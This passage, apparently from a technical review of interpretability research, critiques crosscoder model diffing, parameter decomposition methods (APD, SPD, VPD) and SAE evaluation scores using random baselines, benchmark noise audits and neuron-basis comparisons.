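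Even a correct label doesn't mean fine-tuning created the concept. Some of the ten models had become broadly harmful after training on narrow data such as bad medical advice. Kassem and colleagues found a latent for this behavior among those that looked most specific to fine-tuning, but steering the original model with it also produced harmful answers. The original model could already use this direction, though it normally didn't. Minder and colleagues likewise say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

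In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found more direct evidence of wrong labels under BatchTopK. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and, for each model, took the 500 latents whose decoder vectors were longest relative to the other model's. They translated each latent's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Many of the supposedly exclusive latents had nearly the same effect in both models.

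Their alternative reserves some latents for each model and fixes the other model's decoder at zero for those latents. On synthetic data, it recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually gave more false positives. Decoder length can't identify these false positives because the other model's decoder is zero by design, so the labels need a test from outside the crosscoder.

The cutoff also affects what a label means. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) counts latents as specific to one model if their Δ is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Under the formula for Δ, a latent at 0.7 has a decoder for the other model that is still 60% as long. Decoder lengths can also mislead in crosscoders that compare layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that standard crosscoders spread their decoder lengths evenly across a model's layers, although the average latent depended on only two.

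A crosscoder run that stops early is likely to miss some genuine differences between models. In the synthetic experiments by Jiralerspong and Bricken, all three crosscoder designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. The random seed also affects which differences a run finds. A Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs of their main design, but a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

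## Parameter decomposition: results that held in a narrow range of settings

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, whereas SAEs and crosscoders split its activations. The first parameter decomposition method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks only when its settings were almost exactly right. Two later methods were less sensitive to their settings. The second also added a stricter test, in which an optimizer searches for the most damaging way to remove the parts that a decomposition labels as unneeded.

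### Splitting weights instead of activations

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It writes all of a network's parameters θ as a sum of components:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

Training has three aims:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's actual parameters.
- Minimality: on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
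- Simplicity: each component uses as few layers and as low a rank as possible. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, much as an SAE latent does.

Suppose a layer takes two features as input and has a weight matrix W with columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Let P_1 contain only the first column and P_2 only the second, with zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, and they add up to W, as faithfulness requires. On the input (2, 0), P_1 gives (2, 0), the same as W, and P_2 gives (0, 0), so P_1 alone is enough for this input. SAEs have no faithfulness constraint, since their dictionaries don't have to add up to anything in the network.

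### The preset number in APD

APD repeats these steps during training, as its developers describe in a summary post, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, and in the paper:

1. Run the network and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Keep the components with the largest estimates, an average of k per input.
3. Run the network with only those components, and penalize any difference from its normal output.
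4. Penalize the rank of the components in use, and any difference between the sum of all components and the original parameters.

The researcher has to choose k in advance. As with L0 in an SAE, nobody knows the correct value for a real network. The small example shows how a wrong value can affect the result.

If k is too low, training favors merging components. Suppose both features are always present and k is 1. On the input (1, 1), W gives (1.6, 0.8), and using either true component alone gives a squared error of 1. A single component equal to W has no error on any input, but it is just the original layer. The merged component has rank two, so the simplicity penalty discourages merging, but no other part of the training objective does.

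If k is too high, training doesn't favor the correct components over incorrect ones. Suppose only one feature is present at a time and k is 2. We can split P_2 into one component with the column (0.6, 0) and another with the column (0, 0.8), which together reproduce the output exactly. The correct decomposition also reproduces it, using P_2 and a second component that does nothing on that input. In both cases the components in use have a total rank of two, so we can't detect the false split from the output or the rank penalty.

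Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD found the known mechanisms only in a very narrow range of settings, even in toy networks. They suggest three reasons besides the choice of k. First, gradients are often a poor estimate of what removing a component would do. Second, components outside the top k for an input get no gradient on that input, so training can't easily correct a wrong choice. Third, the simplicity penalty shrinks the components, which conflicts with making them add up to the original weights. APD also uses a lot of memory, because each component is as large as the whole network.

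### Learned importance and random ablation

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed in June 2025, replaces k with a learned estimate. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

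m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.2 can end up anywhere between 20% and full strength. Training penalizes changes in the network's output under these masks, and a separate penalty pushes the importances toward zero. The number of active subcomponents can therefore vary from input to input.

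Partial ablation catches errors that fully removing all the unimportant parts together would miss. Suppose two subcomponents change an output by +3 and −3. Removing both has no effect, so a test that removes all unimportant parts together could label both as unimportant. With independent random masks, their effects no longer cancel, and the average squared error is 1.5. APD's developers already had this requirement in mind. They explain in the comments on their post that a component counts as inactive only if partially removing it is also harmless. But APD's training checked only the case where every inactive component was fully removed.

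SPD did well on the toy models of superposition. The table compares the columns of the true weight matrix with their closest subcomponents.

| Toy network | Average best cosine | Average length ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

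The cosine is weak evidence for the two-dimensional networks. The run on the first one had 20 subcomponents, and the best of 20 random directions in a plane would typically have a cosine of about 0.98. The length ratios are more informative, since APD's were only about 0.9. In the 5-feature run, the 15 subcomponents other than the five correct ones also shrank to almost nothing. APD failed on the networks with an added identity matrix (a layer that passes its input through unchanged), while SPD split that layer into exactly as many subcomponents as it had dimensions.

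A harder toy network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. SPD split its input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. This run started with 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it couldn't have found more, but a run on a two-layer version started with 400 and still ended with 100.

SPD's success on the output matrix is less certain. APD had split the matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on almost every input, which suggests a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the APD result to a badly chosen k. But they hadn't been sure of the correct answer beforehand, and SPD also produced roughly one subcomponent per feature when its importance penalty was too strong. They reject that decomposition because many importances fell well below 1 and the reconstruction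 was poor.

"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" shows this network's decomposition at five penalty strengths. At the two lowest, one feature activated many subcomponents of the input matrix, and at the two highest, the importances shrank. Only the middle strength gave the intended result. The paper describes the penalty as much more forgiving than k, but SPD still needed tuning, and the two- and three-layer networks gave different results with different seeds.

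One proposed test for networks whose mechanisms nobody knows is to insert a known mechanism. A researcher could add an identity matrix to a language model and check whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank component. This would test SPD's settings on the real network instead of a toy model.

### Why random masks miss the worst cases

In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a third method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 were active at each position in the text.

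VPD keeps SPD's random masks and adds adversarial ones. An optimizer adjusts the values of r, step by step, to make the network's output as wrong as possible. It can't mask subcomponents with an importance of 1, so if the importances are right, it shouldn't be able to make the output much worse.

Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change an output by 0.1, half of them upward and half downward:

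- Removing all of them causes no error, because they cancel.
- Random masks cause a typical error of about 0.3.
- Removing only the 50 that push upward causes an error of 5.

With thousands of subcomponents, random masks always give an average strength close to one half, so random training almost never tests combinations in which most subcomponents are off. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a control without the adversarial loss, and it did much worse when the unimportant subcomponents were close to fully off. Adversarial masks could make the output of such decompositions worse than random.

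The difference also matters for explaining a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction twice, once with plain masks equal to the importances and once with random and adversarial masks. The table gives the probability of "her" for each result.

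| Test | 6 subcomponents, found with plain masks | 150 subcomponents, found with adversarial masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents can produce the prediction "her", but they don't account for everything that affects it. They look like a complete explanation under random masks, yet they predict "her" better than the full model does, which means they leave out parts of the model that favor other words.

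A second example compares the tests with a direct intervention. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the second attention layer at that position lowers the probability to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same subcomponents from their explanation, the probability stayed near 1 under plain masks but fell to about 0.02 under adversarial ones, which matches the real model's behavior.

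### How robust the decomposition was

Even the milder tests raised the language model's prediction loss, which was ordinarily 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with the sum of all the subcomponents, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero. The original model's loss had fallen below 2.94 after only 12% of its training.

For the adversarial test, Bushnaq and colleagues used new masks that training had not already adapted to. The damage, measured as KL divergence from the original model's predictions, depended heavily on how long the optimizer ran:

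| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. After 160 steps, the masked model was far worse than that, although the optimizer had changed only the parts that the decomposition labeled as fully or partly removable. The damage was still growing at 320 steps, so the table doesn't show the worst case.

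Even a correct decomposition can't be completely robust, however. In superposition, unused circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, like the 100 subcomponents above. An optimizer that can choose new masks for every input can always make that noise add up instead. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make it use the same masks for every text in a batch. The noise often points in opposite directions on different texts, so the optimizer has to find faults that affect many of them.

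This leaves no clear passing score. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers would actually perform, such as removing everything related to biology and checking that other topics are unaffected. They didn't run a broad test of this kind. They edited one subcomponent to change how the model completes emoticons, an example they chose because it looked easy. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

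VPD did well on a different test of the whole decomposition, a comparison with transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with a sparse approximation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders to reproduce the model's final output while each one received the original model's activations. With those inputs, the transcoders raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18. When each received activations already altered by the earlier transcoders, they raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both arrangements and when only one layer was changed at a time. The transcoders had learned to fit the kind of inputs they were trained on, and a test with only those inputs would have ranked them above VPD.

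### Agreement between seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained VPD with five seeds and measured the average best-match cosine between runs. They did the same for transcoders trained with the usual loss for reconstructing each layer's output, and for transcoders trained with a loss on the model's final output.

| | Between seeds | Before training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
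| VPD, read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | not given |
| Single-layer transcoders, usual loss | 0.81 | not given |
| Single-layer transcoders, final-output loss | 0.44 | not given |

The score for whole subcomponents is lower partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions. Two subcomponents with a cosine of 0.7 in both would score only 0.49. Much of the agreement must also be partial. If 40% of subcomponents matched perfectly and the rest were random, the write directions would score about 0.48, as they did, but whole subcomponents would score about 0.41, which they did not.

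Some disagreement is unavoidable when subcomponents are always active together. The 50 subcomponents of the toy network's output matrix can point in any set of directions that adds up to the same matrix. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant said that VPD would similarly have trouble separating circuits in the same layer of the language model if they are active at every position. Grouping such subcomponents before comparing them should remove this disagreement, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so it may have missed some of the right groups.

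Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They think a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether a decomposition reflects the network's computation. But they report the adversarial results and the case studies for only one main run. Repeating the adversarial test on the other seeds would show whether the runs are equally good or some are worse.

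The low agreement also weakens one of the paper's arguments that VPD doesn't split mechanisms when given more subcomponents. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in a half-size run had two or more matches above 0.5 in a run eight times larger, compared with 57% for transcoders. But if even the best match is often below 0.5, few subcomponents could have two above it. Better evidence is that the number of live subcomponents hardly changed as the total increased eightfold, while sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same.

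### Settings and training curves

VPD has no preset k, but its results still depend on its settings. Bushnaq and colleagues list six that usually need adjusting for a new model. The strength of the importance penalty, the learning rate and the adversarial optimizer's learning rate need the most adjustment. If the importance penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs poorly, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once. The number of subcomponents matters less, and Bushnaq and colleagues recommend up to about twice as many as the model turns out to need.

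The usual training curves don't reliably show whether a run has converged. VPD lowers the exponent in its importance penalty from 2 to 0.4 over the whole run, so the objective is still changing at the last step. As a result, the number of active subcomponents starts high and keeps falling. A researcher can't extend a finished run to check for further change without also deciding how to set the exponent. Repeating the full schedule at twice the length would be a fairer check.

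The adversarial loss from training can mislead too. To save computation, training reuses one set of masks and updates them three times per step, so the decomposition could learn to resist those masks in particular. The main run ended with an adversarial loss of 0.57 in training and 0.93 with new masks, partly because each training step masks only some of the matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the loss with new masks and the number of active subcomponents as the most important measures. They often monitor reconstruction under plain masks too, but consider it useful only because VPD doesn't train for it directly. A decomposition trained for that score could score almost perfectly without reflecting the model's computation.

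Compute limits how many of these checks researchers can run. The main run took 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, which is a quarter of the number the language model was trained on. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed by decomposing only the parts of the network that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large catch-all component. They report reproducible circuits in small language models. If this method saves enough compute, researchers could repeat a decomposition with several seeds and penalty strengths before interpreting it.

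## Random baselines: quality scores that untrained features also pass

A researcher who repeats a decomposition still needs a score to judge each run. If that score levels off, the tool may have finished learning, or the score may not depend on what the tool learns. An interpretability score that settles at 0.90 means much less if an SAE with random directions would get 0.87 than if it would get 0.50.

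The random null provides this comparison for agreement between dictionaries. Researchers have built controls for other scores by randomizing either the network or part of the SAE. Several popular scores barely changed in either case.

### How a language model scores a latent

An SAE can have far more latents than people could examine, so researchers often use language models to describe them and check the descriptions. In automated interpretability scoring, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short explanation, such as "words for kindness". A language model then uses only that explanation to predict where the latent is active, and the score measures how accurate its predictions are. There are three common versions of the prediction task:

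- In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation with the real activations. This is expensive to run.
- In detection, the model picks out the texts that contain tokens on which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, the texts have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the latent is really active on the marked ones.

A high score shows that a short description can capture the latent's pattern, but the network may not have learned that pattern. For example, a latent that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to describe and predict, but even an untrained network that receives the word as input could give an SAE enough information to detect the word.

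### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on altered versions of the same models:

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
| --- | --- |
| Re-randomized, with embeddings | All weights are random, but each matrix keeps its original mean and variance |
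| Re-randomized, without embeddings | The same, except that the vectors for input and output tokens stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The weights are the ones the model had before training |
| Noise control | The weights stay as trained, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

In the noise control, the word "bank" enters the network as a different vector each time, so an SAE has nothing consistent to detect. In the random networks, each word still enters as its own fixed vector.

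The SAEs were TopK with k = 32 and 64 latents for every dimension of the activations. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described and scored 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the trained network scored higher. This is consistent with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to separate trained from random one-layer networks.

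Trained and random networks were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. Most of the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, but a subset of the experiments gave similar results with a billion, so short training probably wasn't the cause.

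One measure did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a latent active on only one token has entropy 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over four tokens has entropy 2. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers contain more abstract features. In random networks it stayed low, so most latents seemed to detect only one or a few tokens.

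The SAEs may have described the random networks correctly, because a random network passes on information about its input words, and latents for single words describe that information accurately. A high score is therefore not evidence that the network learned something. Entropy doesn't measure quality by itself either, since it was consistently high in the noise control, where the latents had no describable pattern.

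Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the usual scores as useful but insufficient, routinely run randomized controls, and measure how abstract the latents are. Randomized controls can work well when the score depends on specific learned content. For board reconstruction in OthelloGPT, for example, the random network scored far below the trained one.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

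Scoring features from a random network tests whether the score reflects what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a score reflects what the SAE learned, starting with synthetic data. The experimenters packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and L0.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed because of their objectives or training.

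In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The way the experimenters chose the frequencies helps explain why reconstruction didn't reveal the problem. They drew the logarithm of each frequency evenly between two limits, 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2. The share of all feature activations that comes from features more common than p is then approximately

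1 − p / 10^−1.2

The most common 9% of features have frequencies above about 0.026 and account for about 59% of all activations. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarest 57% of features and lose only about 1% of the activity it has to reconstruct.

These data were also unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. SAEs do better on *SynthSAEBench*, which has one for every 23, so the 7% to 9% isn't an estimate of what share of features an SAE finds in a language model.

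### What stays trained in a partly random SAE

On real activations nobody can count the true features, so the experimenters built three partly random SAEs and compared them with fully trained ones. These baselines differ in which weights training can change:

| Baseline | What is random | What training can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Decoder | The decoder directions | The encoder |
| Frozen Encoder | The encoder directions | The decoder and the activation thresholds |
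| Soft-Frozen Decoder | The starting decoder directions | The encoder, and the decoder as long as each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start |

The SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The baselines had the same starting weights and data order as the fully trained SAEs. The table combines the paper's main comparisons with its results for the two fully frozen designs.

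| Score | Fully trained | Main baseline result | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | not given | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The frozen designs' probing scores come from an L0 of 225, where the fully trained SAE also scored 0.70. The test for causal editing is RAVEL. For example, the experimenters use a trained mask to select which latent values for "Paris" to replace with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

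The near-matches in explained variance and causal editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature, so the permitted movement is large. Both scores were clearly lower when the decoder directions were fixed.

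The trained encoder matters even more for interpretability and probing, because both scores depend only on when latents are active. An SAE with a frozen decoder can learn to detect real concepts but write them in random directions, and neither score would change. The Frozen Encoder is therefore the right baseline for both scores. It did worse on interpretability, but on probing, where chance is 0.50, its random encoder directions achieved three-quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. One reason is that the test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some will match a concept by luck.

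*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore gives good evidence that these scores can't validate a dictionary's directions, though most of its comparisons across sparsity levels used a single seed. It doesn't show that training an SAE achieves nothing, and the paper presents the result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

The idea for the Soft-Frozen Decoder came from an SAE whose loss leveled off early, while its decoder directions were still near their starting values. The experimenters suspect that small adjustments to a large random dictionary can achieve most of the reduction in loss. If so, a researcher who stops training when the loss is flat may get a dictionary much like the soft-frozen one, and it would still score well on the usual benchmarks.

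### How noisy the benchmark scores are

Many papers take their scores from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six of its tests. He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed, so any difference between the results was noise.

If a score's standard deviation over these reruns is s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the difference has to exceed 2.78 times s√2, or about 3.93s, to be reliable at the 95% level.

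| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

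Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses its classifier settings more carefully. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures how much of a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue disappears when the experimenter ablates the latents most associated with that cue. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, and measures whether ablating the latents for one class damages that class's classifier more than the others.

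The partly random SAEs scored 0.03 lower than the fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability. That gap is about twice the smallest reliable difference, so the fully trained SAEs probably had a small real advantage. The 0.03 gap in sparse probing is within the noise. These comparisons are rough because the thresholds for a reliable difference come from a different SAE and don't include variation between training runs.

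### Scores that can't rank similar SAEs

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between similar designs, so Chanin also tested whether the scores can tell such designs apart. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored every run at ten points during training. A useful score should differ more between variants than between seeds or between neighboring points in one run.

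Only seven of 34 scores clearly passed. Four were reconstruction measures, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. On ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. Anyone who trained each variant once could have reported any of those three variants as an improvement.

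The scores also ranked these similar SAEs inconsistently, with an average rank correlation between scores of only 0.08. The correlation was 0.44 in another experiment with four SAEs that differed more, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. In that experiment too, every benchmark score fluctuated more during training than the squared reconstruction error did. A small rise or dip in one of these scores is therefore weak evidence that training is still improving the dictionary or has begun to damage it.

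### Why the audit rejects SCR and TPP

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench* and compared their scores with how closely their decoder directions matched the true features. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so he assumed they had no room for the rarer features. A score based on those features should not correlate positively with quality.

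| Rank correlation with the true match | 10 latents ablated | 100 latents | 500 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features the SAE had no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP had no correlation with quality at its standard setting of 10 latents, and it was higher for the features that should have served as a negative control. SCR did better at 10 latents, but at 500 the better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at 10 latents, a perfect SAE, built from the true features and their exact activations, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

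The curves from language-model SAEs are equally strong evidence against the scores. With 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued. With 10 latents, SCR still fell in both of the BatchTopK SAEs. A researcher who used these curves to decide when to stop training would stop almost immediately. Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs.

That advice affects some evidence from earlier sections. Brzozowski and Chung used this kind of test to compare aligned and standard SAEs, and their mixed results on Gemma may be due to the test rather than the SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues reported scores for removing misleading cues that barely varied, which is also weak evidence that their dictionaries were equally good.

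Sparse probing did better. On tasks that involved detecting a single feature, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.76 with the true match, depending on how many latents the classifier could use. This partly answers the concern raised by the partly random SAEs, since probing scores do carry some information about the dictionary. But with 16 latents, the scores reached their ceiling well before the dictionaries were correct. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on these tasks, while the average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

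Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because both need a real language model or real text. RAVEL shows why precision isn't enough. Its disentanglement score was among the most repeatable and could separate similar variants, but the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored as well as the fully trained SAE.

### Neurons as a baseline without a trained dictionary

A network's own neurons are another baseline. They require no choice of dictionary size, sparsity penalty or training length, and two people who study the same network study the same neurons. If SAE latents are no better than neurons for some purpose, training the SAE has added nothing for that purpose.

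For several years, few researchers took neurons seriously as an alternative. Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are the most natural units of a network's computation but not natural units for people to understand. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) recently found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's feedforward layers are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they built a method for tracing circuits from neurons.

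*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

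Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits behind the 90% as preliminary. The figure depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. It is also easier to find an explanation that links two uses after the fact than one that predicts a new use. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

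The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct tests. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations of the experts' neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

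Random text is an easy contrast because most of it has nothing to do with a neuron's topic. A stricter test in the same paper replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Unlike a fuzzing score, this tests what the neuron does in the network.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) provides a different kind of evidence by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". A low interpretability score could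 therefore reflect a poor description rather than a neuron with no coherent role.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't confirm the estimate that 90% of poles have one main function. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. So reading single neurons may show which concepts the model uses without giving a compact account of how it recalls the fact.

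*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### What the neuron results leave open

The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve many more neurons in a larger model.

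The result also depends on which neurons the experimenter counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one subnetwork that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, rather than the original 7.8%. A small rise in loss can also hide a substantial change, as it did in Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition.

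Another control tested whether the neurons themselves were selective. In mixture-of-experts models, neurons can look specialized because the model sorts the tokens before they reach an expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced this sorting with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective on the new groups. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this control on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and also plans to test the 90% claim directly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs.

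Studying neurons avoids the problems of training a dictionary, but researchers still have to choose a score. To test a score, a researcher can use the same procedure to describe the neurons of a re-randomized copy of the network, as Heap and colleagues did for SAE latents. If those descriptions score equally well, the score is again little evidence of what the network learned. A comparison between neurons and latents should take both from the same feedforward layer, use the same number of active units, and apply the same tests. An SAE trained on the residual stream has no matching set of neurons, so the partly random baselines are the more direct check.
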